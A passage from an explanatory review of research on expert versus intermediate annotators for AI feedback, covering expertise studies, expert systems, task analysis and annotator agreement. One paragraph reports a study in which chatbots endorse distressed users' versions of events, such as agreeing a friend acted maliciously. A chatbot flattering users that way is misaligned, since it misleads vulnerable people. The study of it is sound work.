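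The experiment compared experts with beginners, who differ more than top experts and deliberate intermediates do. *Experts’ Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing* (Lachner and Nückles, 2013) is more relevant because it compares experts with intermediates. Novices who studied experts' explanations worked actively on the ideas, while those who studied intermediates' explanations mostly paraphrased the text. Experts' explanations also helped novices more with new problems, and follow-up research attributed most of that advantage to cohesion, which is how clearly each statement connects to the next. The explanations' level of abstraction made no difference.

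This finding counts against the view that intermediates explain better because they still remember the steps. Listing the steps and connecting them are different skills, and the ability to connect them seems to keep improving with expertise. The finding is consistent with Hinds and colleagues' result that experts' explanations carry over to new problems, but not with their account of why.

Near-beginners may know better than experts what a reader will find hard. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long first-time users of a mobile phone would need for tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time, according to the training company OpenSesame. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate experience may predict best. The study measured predicted times, not explanations, but a person who thinks a step is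 obvious is likely to leave it out of an explanation.

Even brief study can make people worse at judging what beginners know. In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made the estimates worse, apparently because it took away useful clues to how hard a question was. In other experiments, warning people about this bias did not reduce it. A developer who wants feedback that beginners can follow would do better to show a beginner a draft than to rely on a warning. Research on students' writing has similarly compared comments from experts and peers.

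### Overrating one's own explanations

People may overestimate how well they can explain a topic, which matters if a developer looks for good explainers by asking applicants what they can explain well. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* describes how psychologists test for this. People rate how well they understand something, such as how a zipper works, then try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower, which suggests that the first was too high.

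In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil used this approach to study expertise. People with more education judged their ability to explain everyday topics quite accurately. But they overrated their ability to explain topics from their own college major, and realized this only when they had to give an explanation. A further experiment traced the error to graduates not noticing that they had forgotten details they once knew.

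Fisher and Keil called this a curse of expertise, but a college major makes someone a deliberate intermediate at most, so their result is a reason for caution about intermediates at least as much as about top experts. It also seems to conflict with encapsulation, in which the details remain available. Both could be true if doctors keep using their knowledge in the clinic while many graduates stop using theirs. If so, a developer should prefer people who work in the field to people who once studied it.

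The ratings are an imperfect measure of what people know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* also found that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings for unrelated things, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. Someone who overrates their explanation may still explain better than a more modest colleague. A simple precaution is to ask applicants for a sample explanation and have somebody else judge it.

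### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

| Study | Groups compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Boshuizen | Laypeople, medical students, internists | Length of recall and explanation, correctness of diagnosis, number of key concepts |
| van de Wiel and colleagues | Medical students, internists | Length of recall, correctness of diagnosis |
| Wimmers and colleagues | Novices, students, kidney specialists | Length of recall |
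| Eberhard and colleagues | Dental students, specialized dentists | Length of recall, correctness of diagnosis |
| Hinds's phone study | Phone users with different experience | Predictions of what novices find hard, which affects how usable an explanation is |
| Hinds and colleagues | Beginners, experts | Abstractness of instructions, usability for the same task and for a new one |
| Fisher and Keil | Graduates, on familiar topics and on their own major | People's ratings of their own explanations |

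None of these studies measured faithfulness directly. Schmidt and Boshuizen assumed that people's explanations reflected the knowledge they had used while reading, and the students' explanations did get shorter when they had less time to read. But students who read for 30 seconds also remembered fewer symptoms, so they had fewer to explain.

If encapsulation is right, the internist's ten propositions would faithfully describe the doctor's reasoning, because the doctor thought in those few broad concepts. If told to spell everything out, the same doctor would write a longer rationale that was probably correct and easier for others to check, but it would describe the disease rather than how the doctor recognized it. That may not matter for training a model to give good medical answers, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants to know whether the draft's length swayed the annotator.

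A recent method can test faithfulness properly. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the real weights, which they worked out from the choices.

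Participants reported their weights surprisingly well. For a typical participant, the stated and real weights correlated at 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, which was about films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed nearly as high without them. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately than the participant did. So participants were doing more than inferring their reasons from their own behavior. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes into a decision.

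This result is more encouraging than the one from shoppers who explained choices they had never made, and a developer could adapt the experiment. Annotators would judge a hundred pairs of answers that differed in known ways, such as length, tone and whether a warning was present, and then state how much each difference had mattered to them. Running this with top experts and deliberate intermediates would show whose rationales more faithfully reflect their judgments, which counting propositions cannot show.

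The participants in these studies were members of the public, though, and their task was easier than an annotator's. Each home came with its nine attributes already written out, whereas a physician who senses a problem with a chatbot's answer first has to put it into words.

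## The record of knowledge elicitation, from expert systems to task analysis

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies and governments paid engineers to build expert systems, the rule-based programs whose problems the Dreyfus brothers tried to explain. The work was, in effect, a large practical test of whether specialists can put their skill into words. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a doctor or a geologist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases and went back to ask about its mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who promoted the approach, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck, because computers could apply rules far faster than anyone could get them from people.

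Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe how long it took to write down the knowledge for R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts each computer order needed. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, the program had about 3,500. Roughly half of the new rules refined what the program already did, and the rest covered new types of computer and new duties such as laying out cables. R1 eventually handled more than 97 percent of orders for the VAX-11 computer. So people could write this knowledge down, but only after the program had made many mistakes for them to correct.

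The effort was less successful in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) reported that few if any programs had an active role in advising physicians. But a program can fail in a hospital for reasons unrelated to how well experts explain what they know.

Bobrow and colleagues advise engineers to watch experts solve real cases instead of asking them how they do it. The engineer should then solve a case by following the draft rules literally while the expert comments, because experts quickly notice a missing or wrong step. This fits the earlier suggestion that experts find it easier to criticize than to generalize. For Pride, a program that helped Xerox engineers design the paper path in copiers, this process produced a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, plus over 100 pages of appendixes, before anyone wrote any code. The engineers then tried to solve new design problems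 using only the document, which exposed knowledge that the experts had used but not mentioned.

### Why MYCIN could not teach

Stanford's MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections using rules from physicians. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists rated treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had written them. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of the Stanford faculty. For this task, the rules that experts could state were enough to produce expert-level treatment plans.

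That success suggested using the same rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) explains why this didn't work. For patients who have bacterial meningitis and take corticosteroids, when doctors have only circumstantial evidence of the cause, one rule suggests E. coli with a strength of 0.4, Klebsiella with 0.2 and Pseudomonas with 0.1. If a user asked why the program needed information about steroids, it displayed this rule. But it could not explain what steroids have to do with E. coli, because nobody had entered the fact that steroids suppress the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body to cause an infection.

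The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. Rule authors deliberately ordered the conditions within each rule, so that the program checked whether the patient had meningitis before it asked whether the infection was bacterial, but they did not record why. The program tried competing rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason, and a student could easily have mistaken this order for a strategy.

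Clancey's account suggests that the people who wrote MYCIN's rules could explain them but saw no need to record their reasons, since the format had no place for them and the program ran well without them. A developer who collects only labels, or rubric items with no explanation, may lose reasons that the experts could easily have given. The loss matters most in unusual cases, where, as Clancey points out, an expert can break a rule because he can reason about its justification.

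### The paradox of expertise

In a 1983 article on what kind of expert a system should be, Paul Johnson, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, described a "paradox of expertise" in which the knowledge an engineer most wants is often what the expert is least able to talk about. Experts who are asked anyway tend to give an orderly reconstruction of how the task could be done. An engineer can build a program on that account or try to find out how experts really reason, which requires observation and experiments as well as interviews.

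Johnson, Johnson and Little (1984), in *Expertise in Trial Advocacy*, made a similar point about trial lawyers. They wrote that lawyers' accounts of their craft "barely scratch the surface" of what they know, but gave no measurements to support this. They also reprinted a list of ways to identify an expert, such as degrees, awards, publications and recommendations from colleagues, and remarked that it contained no test of performance. A poor explanation from someone chosen this way may therefore be weak evidence of how well top performers explain what they know.

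### The soybean experiment

If Johnson was right, a program that imitates experts' decisions should do better than one that follows their instructions. The computer scientists Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky had already tested this in 1980 on soybean diseases in Illinois. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose disease. A program derived the other set from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

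In 1983 Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, printed examples of both. The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew lists three significant signs: it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. Less rain than normal and temperatures that are at least normal count as confirmation. The significant signs make up 80 percent of the score and the confirming signs 20 percent. A plant that has all the significant signs but only one of the two confirming signs scores

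$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

The program's rule for purple seed stain gives two alternative descriptions of the disease. One has eight conditions, including purple seeds. The other omits the purple color and has only three conditions: normal leaves, abnormal seeds, and seeds of normal size. Presumably the shorter description worked because few other diseases in the collection fitted it, but a pathologist would be unlikely to teach it.

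The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 cases:

| | Rules the pathologists stated | Rules induced from their diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Later writers often quote the figures in the first row, and do so accurately. These figures count a diagnosis as correct if the program agreed with the pathologists. The test therefore shows that the pathologists' stated rules reproduced their own diagnoses less than three-quarters of the time, not that a computer outperformed them.

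The second row shows a better result for the pathologists. Their rules nearly always put the right disease on a list of about three, so the pathologists could clearly say which symptoms go with which disease. The rules were much worse at choosing between similar candidates.

Some of that weakness came from the engineers. Michalski and colleagues explain that if any of downy mildew's important signs is missing, the disease is probably something else. One of those signs is mildew on the lower surface of the leaf. In their worked example the mildew is on the upper surface, yet downy mildew still scores 0.79 and stays on the list as an alternative to powdery mildew. The scoring averages seven signs, so an absence that meant "probably not" to an expert lowered the score only slightly. The researchers tried stricter scoring methods, but averaging worked best for these rules. They also assumed the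 80/20 split and chose a different passing score for each set of rules. The program had learned from 290 cases, while the published comparison does not show how well the pathologists' rules would have done if they had revised them after seeing the errors.

Problems with the surviving data also make the experiment hard to rerun. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham studied the soybean files in a public archive of machine-learning data, and Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, forwarded her findings to the archive. In 144 cases, a plant's stem was recorded as both normal and fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. She could not reproduce the published results for the stated rules, even for simple ones. For one leaf disease, the stated rule required normal or heavier rain while the induced rule required normal or lighter rain, and her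 two versions of the data supported different rules.

Her corrections barely changed her own results, raising average identification from 82.9 to 83.0 percent. These doubts apply to the surviving files, which were not the ones used in 1980, so they don't refute the original figures. But they do mean that outsiders could not repeat the test behind the best-known comparison of experts' rules with experts' verdicts.

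### Learning from verdicts alone

The pathologists' diagnoses were the answer key, so the soybean rules could at best match them. In 1986, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues went further in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application*, using records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. Their program, AQ15, learned from 70 percent of the patients and classified the rest. The figures for AQ15 are for the best of three versions of its rules.

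| Task | AQ15's rules | Specialists | Internists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four lymphatic diagnoses | 82% | 85% (estimate) | 60% (estimate) |
| Predicting whether breast cancer would return | 68% | 64% | Not tested |
| Locating the original tumor, 22 options | 41% | 42% | 32% |

The evidence that AQ15 matched the specialists is weaker than it looks. The doctors' scores for the lymphatic diagnoses are one specialist's guess. In the public version of the breast cancer data, 201 of the 286 patients had no recurrence, so a program that always predicted "no recurrence" would be right 70 percent of the time and beat both AQ15 and the doctors. For the two cancer tasks, AQ15 also learned from what happened to the patients or the actual location of the tumor, not from experts' opinions, so these results support learning from outcomes, which developers seldom have when they ask people to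 rate chatbots.

The tumor task allows a rare comparison between levels of specialization. Four oncologists located the tumor 42 percent of the time, and four internists located it 32 percent of the time. The sample is very small, and the internists only roughly resemble deliberate intermediates because they were qualified doctors working outside their specialty.

A formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, as Goldberg found with his clinicians, though the average correlation with the truth rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with what the faculty later thought of the students, and a formula fitted to those ratings correlated 0.25. In 2008 Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth reviewed five decades of such research,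 covering 249 tasks, and found that replacing judges with models of themselves usually helped.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each factor, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favor. The random formulas predicted about as well as the models of the judges, or better, and formulas with equal weights did better still. So the models' advantage came from applying sensible factors consistently, not from capturing the judges' sense of how much each factor mattered.

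On tasks like these, experts contribute mainly by knowing which factors matter and in which direction, and they can often state this, as the soybean pathologists did. A developer could therefore ask top experts to name the criteria, then infer the weights from their labels instead of asking for them. But Dawes's judges were given a few scores on paper, while an annotator has to find the relevant features in a chatbot's answer, and noticing them may be most of the skill.

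A formula fitted to a person's judgments also leaves that person's reasons unknown. Klein and MacGregor (1988) warn in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that even if the formula predicts the judgments well, its weights may not correspond to anything in the person's thinking.

### Interviewing experts about hard cases

Psychologists responded to the bottleneck by developing better ways to question experts, which they call cognitive task analysis. Klein and MacGregor point out that thinking aloud, as de Groot's chess players did, works poorly on familiar tasks, which experts do quickly and automatically. They also point out that asking "why?" encourages people to elaborate in ways unrelated to their thinking. In studies from the late 1980s, Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues compared thinking aloud with interviews and sorting tasks, and found that thinking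 aloud took the most time for what it produced.

An unfamiliar problem makes an expert talk more, but then the expert is no longer an expert. Klein and MacGregor's critical decision method looks for cases in between, which were unusual but still called for the person's experience. They developed it with fire commanders, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a recent incident in which someone less experienced might have failed.
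2. Let the expert tell the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Draw up a timeline of what happened and what the expert saw and did.
4. Wherever the expert's view of the situation changed, ask what he noticed, what he expected to happen and what he was trying to achieve.
5. Wherever he could have acted differently, ask about the other options and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

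One commander ordered a crowd to move back from a fire because he remembered another fire in which a billboard's supports had burned away and it had crashed into the street. He might never have mentioned the billboard if an interviewer had asked about his general rules for managing crowds.

The method can uncover knowledge that a profession has not written down. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it to ask experienced nurses how they recognized infections in premature babies. More than a third of the signs the nurses described were missing from the medical and nursing literature. But Klein and MacGregor found the signs behind quick decisions especially hard to obtain, and they acknowledge that people remember vivid events more readily.

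Interviewing is also a skill that experts struggle to explain. In *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, Koh, Koedinger and colleagues (2015) studied how one experienced interviewer did it. They analyzed the 473 things he said in eight sessions with six biologists. He repeated the biologist's explanation back to check it 171 times, far more often than the manuals suggest, and asked what the options were only 19 times. He also listened for verbs such as "determine" and "decide", because they often meant that the biologist had skipped over a decision. Existing guides likewise treat "we just knew" as a sign that something is missing.

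An annotation tool could use the same technique. If a doctor writes "this answer just seems unsafe", the tool could prompt the doctor to pick out the sentence that made it seem so. But Koh and colleagues did not measure whether their interviewer's habits made the biologists' accounts more complete, and another good interviewer might work differently.

### How much experts leave out

A few studies have measured how much experts leave out. In 2014 Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They compared each lesson with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with surgeons. On average, the surgeons omitted 51 percent of the actions, 73 percent of the decisions and 71 percent of the relevant clinical knowledge. In interviews about the same procedure, the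 surgeons described 44 percent of the steps without prompting and 66 percent after the interviewer questioned them.

Good questions recovered many of the steps, but about a third were still missing. A surgeon may omit a step because they have lost access to it or because they consider it obvious. Surgeons omitted decisions more often than actions, which is a problem for anyone collecting rationales, since a rationale is supposed to explain a decision.

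Asking several experts helps more. In a study published in 1994, Chin-Jung Chao and Gavriel Salvendy recorded six expert programmers tracking down faults, then asked them to explain their strategies. The table gives the share of the programmers' actions that their explanations covered. The last column gives the calculated share that six such explanations would cover together if the programmers' omissions were unrelated.

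| Type of action | One expert | Six experts combined | Six experts if omissions were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 41% | 87% | 96% |
| Debugging | 53% | 88% | 99% |
| Interpreting | 29% | 62% | 87% |

When six people pool their reasons, the list includes anything that even one of them mentions, whereas a lone correct voter would be outvoted on a label. The shortfall in the last column suggests that experts tend to leave out the same things, just as judges can share mistakes. For interpretation, six experts together left out more than a third of what they did. These studies had no intermediates, who might have left out less because they still work through the steps, or might have had less to tell.

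### Teaching the missing cue

If interviews recover real expertise, people who learn from the results should perform better. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that training based on cognitive task analysis beat other training by 0.87 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the task-analysis group ahead of about 81 percent of the comparison group. There were few usable studies, the effect varied widely with the method and setting, and some of the benefit may have come from extra care in designing the courses. Still, an effect this large is hard to explain if experts' accounts were only reconstructions with no connection to good performance.

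Poultry farmers want to know the sex of day-old chicks, and professional sexers with years of practice can judge about a thousand an hour at a glance, with very high accuracy. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reduced this task, a standard example of a skill that nobody can put into words, to a short set of instructions on where to look and what shape to look for. They worked with a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks. A rounded bump usually means male, and a flat or hollow shape usually means female.

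People with no experience then judged 18 photographs. They were right 60.5 percent of the time before reading the instructions and 84 percent afterwards. A group of professional sexers got 72 percent on the same pictures. After instruction, the novices also had difficulty with the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that both groups were using the same cue.

The novices had not become chick sexers. The photographs included rare and confusing examples, and the professionals scored much lower on them than on the job, which shows how different the pictures were from live birds. A working sexer has to pick up each chick, open it and judge it in under a second. But the result shows that a skill can seem impossible to put into words only because nobody has asked the right question about it. It also changes the economics of hiring experts. By the earlier rule that a label is worth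 (2p − 1)², instruction raised the value of each novice's label from 0.04 to 0.46, so a few hours with one expert made every later novice label about ten times as useful.

### Whether anyone asked intermediates

Most of this research assumed that experts were the people to ask. In *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Hoffman (2005) ranks people on a scale borrowed from the craft guilds, from novice through apprentice and journeyman to expert and master. A journeyman, who can do a day's work unsupervised, is close to a deliberate intermediate. In Hoffman's guide, experts supply the "gold standard", and researchers study journeymen and apprentices to find out what training they need.

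Bobrow and colleagues warned against using an "eager and bright" beginner. But they also insisted on experts who could articulate what they were doing, which would exclude masters who couldn't explain their work. Klein and MacGregor noted that senior people are often too busy for long interviews, and that less talkative people may decline even if they are the best qualified. The "experts" in this literature may therefore include quite a few articulate people from the middle of their profession, chosen because they were available and willing to talk.

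Some studies made partial comparisons. In 1990 Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues tested elicitation techniques on people with different levels of expertise, but they wanted to know which technique to use rather than whom to ask. A study that Klein and MacGregor describe compared how student tank commanders and their instructors read a situation, and found the instructors more sensitive to details of the context. Neither study tested whether a program built on journeymen's rules would work as well as one built on experts'. It might for routine work, since *How Expert Should an Expert System Be?* describes a program that found faults in computers adequately with little knowledge of how the machines were built or worked.

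Hoffman gives an example of what such a program would miss. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see of the downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No manual would contain that rule, so an intermediate who had learned from manuals would be unlikely to know it. But once she stated it, anyone with a view of downtown could apply it.

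Knowledge engineers usually wrote down the rules for the experts. Bobrow and colleagues say that interviewing and organizing knowledge take their own training, and that nobody should expect experts to do this for themselves. In AI feedback, a deliberate intermediate could take the knowledge engineer's place. The intermediate would draft a rationale for the expert's label, apply the expert's criteria literally to new answers, and show the expert the cases where the criteria gave the wrong result. Bobrow and colleagues also warn that after working with experts for a while, knowledge engineers sometimes start to believe they have become experts too.

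## Comparisons of labels from annotators of different skill

Knowledge engineers seldom consulted people of intermediate skill. Researchers who collect labels do use them, since students cost less than specialists, but most of their comparisons of annotators are still between experts and crowdworkers.

In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to redo five language tasks that experts had already labeled. When the task was to rate the emotion in a headline, about four workers' labels had to be averaged to match one expert's. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, still says that pooled labels from non-experts can be reliable for general tasks of this sort. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in translations that crowdworkers had already rated. The professionals ranked the translation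 systems very differently from the crowdworkers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic scores matched the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

The tasks probably explain the difference. Almost anyone can tell that a headline is sad, but a hurried reader can miss a mistake in a fluent translation. Judging chatbots' answers is now much more like judging the translations.

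### Near-experts and deep experts

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing top experts with intermediates. It checks an automated judge, a language model that scores the long research reports other AI systems write in answer to computer-science questions. The judge scores relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), recall (how many of the necessary points the report covers), and two aspects of the citations.

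The researchers hired five people through the freelancing site Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, for about $31 an hour. For each question, an annotator read three reports, assessed each quality separately and then ranked the reports by overall preference. Each set of three reports took about 90 minutes.

In the "near-expert" condition, four of the annotators picked existing questions in or near their own field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The table shows how often an annotator and the judge gave the same verdict on a pair of reports, with a tie as one possible verdict.

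| Verdict compared | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether the citations given support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether every claim has full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but not yet how a deep expert would. That may be right, but the study is weak evidence for it. "Near" and "deep" describe how well a person's knowledge matched the question, not separate groups of people. The same four annotators took part in both conditions, and a fifth, a mathematician, joined for the second. Using the same people mostly cancels out differences in temperament, but it also means nobody in the study was a deliberate intermediate in the sense used here. The near-experts were also often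 working in their own field, because the researchers prioritized those questions.

The deep experts had also written their own questions. People who write a question usually have a particular answer in mind, so the experts may have been stricter or more idiosyncratic for that reason rather than because they knew more.

The two conditions also differed in one of the AI systems, because the researchers could not get access to Elicit the second time and used Falcon instead. This probably doesn't explain the drop in overall agreement. In an earlier round, annotators and the judge had disagreed so often about Elicit's reports that leaving them out raised agreement from 51.6 to 58.9 percent, so replacing Elicit should, if anything, have raised agreement.

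The bigger problem is the small amount of data. The near-expert figures come from 20 questions and 60 pairs, and the deep-expert figures from 25 questions and 75 pairs. Even if every pair were independent, the 7.7-point gap in overall preference would be smaller than its standard error of about 8.4 points, and the three pairs that come from one person's ranking are not independent. The rise in agreement on relevance is about 1.3 standard errors, but the rank correlation between the annotators' and the judge's relevance scores fell from 0.26 to 0.23. For overall preference, the rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.25, in the same direction as agreement.

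In a follow-up, the researchers took the ten questions with the most disagreement from each condition and showed the annotators 151 passages on whose relevance they and the judge had disagreed, along with the judge's reasons where it had given any. Annotators in both conditions kept their own verdict only 15 to 17 percent of the time. But near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective (p = 0.004, though all 151 decisions come from five people). If annotators can see a model's verdict as they work, those with shallower knowledge are more likely to copy it.

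### How often experts agree with one another

For GDPval, a 2025 test of AI on real work tasks, OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to compare pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. Two human graders agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the human graders 66 percent of the time. OpenAI did not have less experienced people grade the same work, so GDPval does not show whether the professionals' experience affected their grading.

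That 71 percent isn't directly comparable to the 55.0 percent that Hwang and colleagues found when two annotators ranked reports on randomly assigned questions, because the lower figure counts it as a disagreement when only one annotator declares a tie. Giving those cases half credit raises it to 82.9 percent. Agreement also depends on which systems wrote the reports. Annotators agreed on 73.1 percent of pairs from a strong system and a weak one, but only 55.3 percent of pairs from two of the best. As AI systems get better and more alike, agreement among experts will fall even if the experts remain equally skilled.

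Agreement between groups can show something about skill only if the groups judge the same items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), four groups used the same written codebook to answer yes-or-no questions about the same political texts, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. One group was five recruited specialists with doctorates who work on the topics in question. Another was the researchers themselves, three PhD students trained in political science but not specialists in all of these topics. They are about as close to deliberate intermediates as any group in this research. The other two groups were crowdworkers and 13 language models.

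The researchers chose twenty texts from each of two earlier studies, the ten on which the models agreed most ("easy") and the ten on which they agreed least ("hard"). The table shows how often two labels matched.

| Labels compared | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Two PhD students | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| A specialist and a PhD student | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A specialist and a language model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
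| A specialist and a crowdworker | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60.4% | 65.6% |

Two people labeling by coin toss would agree half the time, so the specialists' agreement on the hard texts was not far above chance, and their expertise did not settle what the texts meant. The PhD students did just as well as the specialists by this measure. Each column has only 20 texts, so small differences, such as the crowdworkers' slightly better match with specialists on the hard texts, may well be due to chance.

 

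These texts had no answer key, however, so agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels were accurate. A shared codebook also narrows the gap between groups, because it tells everyone which rules to apply and gives specialists little chance to use their extra knowledge. A developer who can specify a task that fully has a good case for hiring intermediates, but a task like ranking two research reports by overall quality is harder to reduce to rules.

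### What untrained raters miss

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) found that communication experts agreed with each other more than with crowdworkers even about emotional support, which laypeople might expect to judge as well as anyone. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models rated 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds, using 21 questions such as how far the responder validated the other person's emotions. Corrected for chance, the median agreement was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and a language model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers.

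In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts saw this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers, one called it validating, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, one thought it showed understanding, and one called it dismissive. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The raters of one set of conversations had received an hour of training, but this did not close the gap, and neither did averaging several people's ratings. Deliberate intermediates have far more training than that, so we can infer little about them from this result.

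In one set of conversations, however, the people who had asked for support also rated the responses. The crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers and the support seekers were both just being generous. But if the goal is to predict how a response will make someone feel, that person's own rating seems a better standard than an expert's.

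A response that feels good can still do harm. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) examined whether chatbots endorse a distressed user's version of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend acted out of malice. Two raters from a university counseling program and about three laypeople per response labeled the same 60 responses. When both trained raters had marked a particular kind of endorsement, the majority of laypeople also marked it in 60 percent of cases (18 of 30), compared with 86 percent for soothing behavior.

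The laypeople also rated responses written in the voice of a friend and in the voice of a therapist as about equally helpful, although the friend-voiced responses contained more endorsement and fewer other ways to see the situation. A developer who collected only their preferences would miss this difference. The trained raters were also an imperfect standard. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, and counting only the cases that both of them marked leaves out the disputed ones.

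Readers trained in writing also judge prose differently from lay readers. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups compare passages by trained writers with AI imitations of well-known authors. When the AI was only prompted, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the trained readers came to prefer the AI's passages too. So the trained readers were responding to a quality of the writing that a better model could supply, and a developer who relied on lay readers might not have known it was missing. Graduate students of writing are closer to deliberate intermediates than to prizewinning novelists, and their labels still differed considerably from the public's.

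### Noise or different standards

Experts, like other annotators, may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things from an answer. Collecting more labels averages out only the mistakes.

In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the specialists and PhD students disagreed mainly on the hard texts, which careless mistakes would not explain. Across the study's 14 tasks, the crowdworkers also disagreed more on hard texts than on easy ones, although the two tasks in the table above don't show this. But they often disagreed on easy texts too, where carelessness is a likelier cause. Much of the disagreement on hard texts came from the instructions. After the researchers rewrote one task's vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, chance-corrected agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

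Hwang and colleagues found signs that annotators applied different standards. One annotator's overall preferences followed that person's own scores for relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations were sound. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces most disagreements in chatbot preference data to causes such as vague prompts and differences in taste about style. For a two-word prompt, one annotator may reasonably want a short answer and another a full guide.

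In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so collecting more labels from the same people would not have removed it.

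Experts can also be inconsistent with themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Carelessness alone does not explain the changes, because the same sequence of labels started one step earlier or later.

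A developer can tell the two explanations apart the same way, by showing annotators some items again after a few weeks. Annotators who repeat their own verdicts but still differ from their colleagues probably have different standards. If they contradict themselves, their labels are noisy or the question is unclear. Discussion is a less reliable test. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that researchers on an earlier project agreed on which summary was better about 65 to 80 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of the time after discussion. They may have caught each other's mistakes, or the less confident ones may have given way.

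High agreement within a group can also be misleading. *Counting on Consensus* warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias. Intermediates who learned from the same outdated textbook may agree for the same reason.

### Reward models trained on each group's labels

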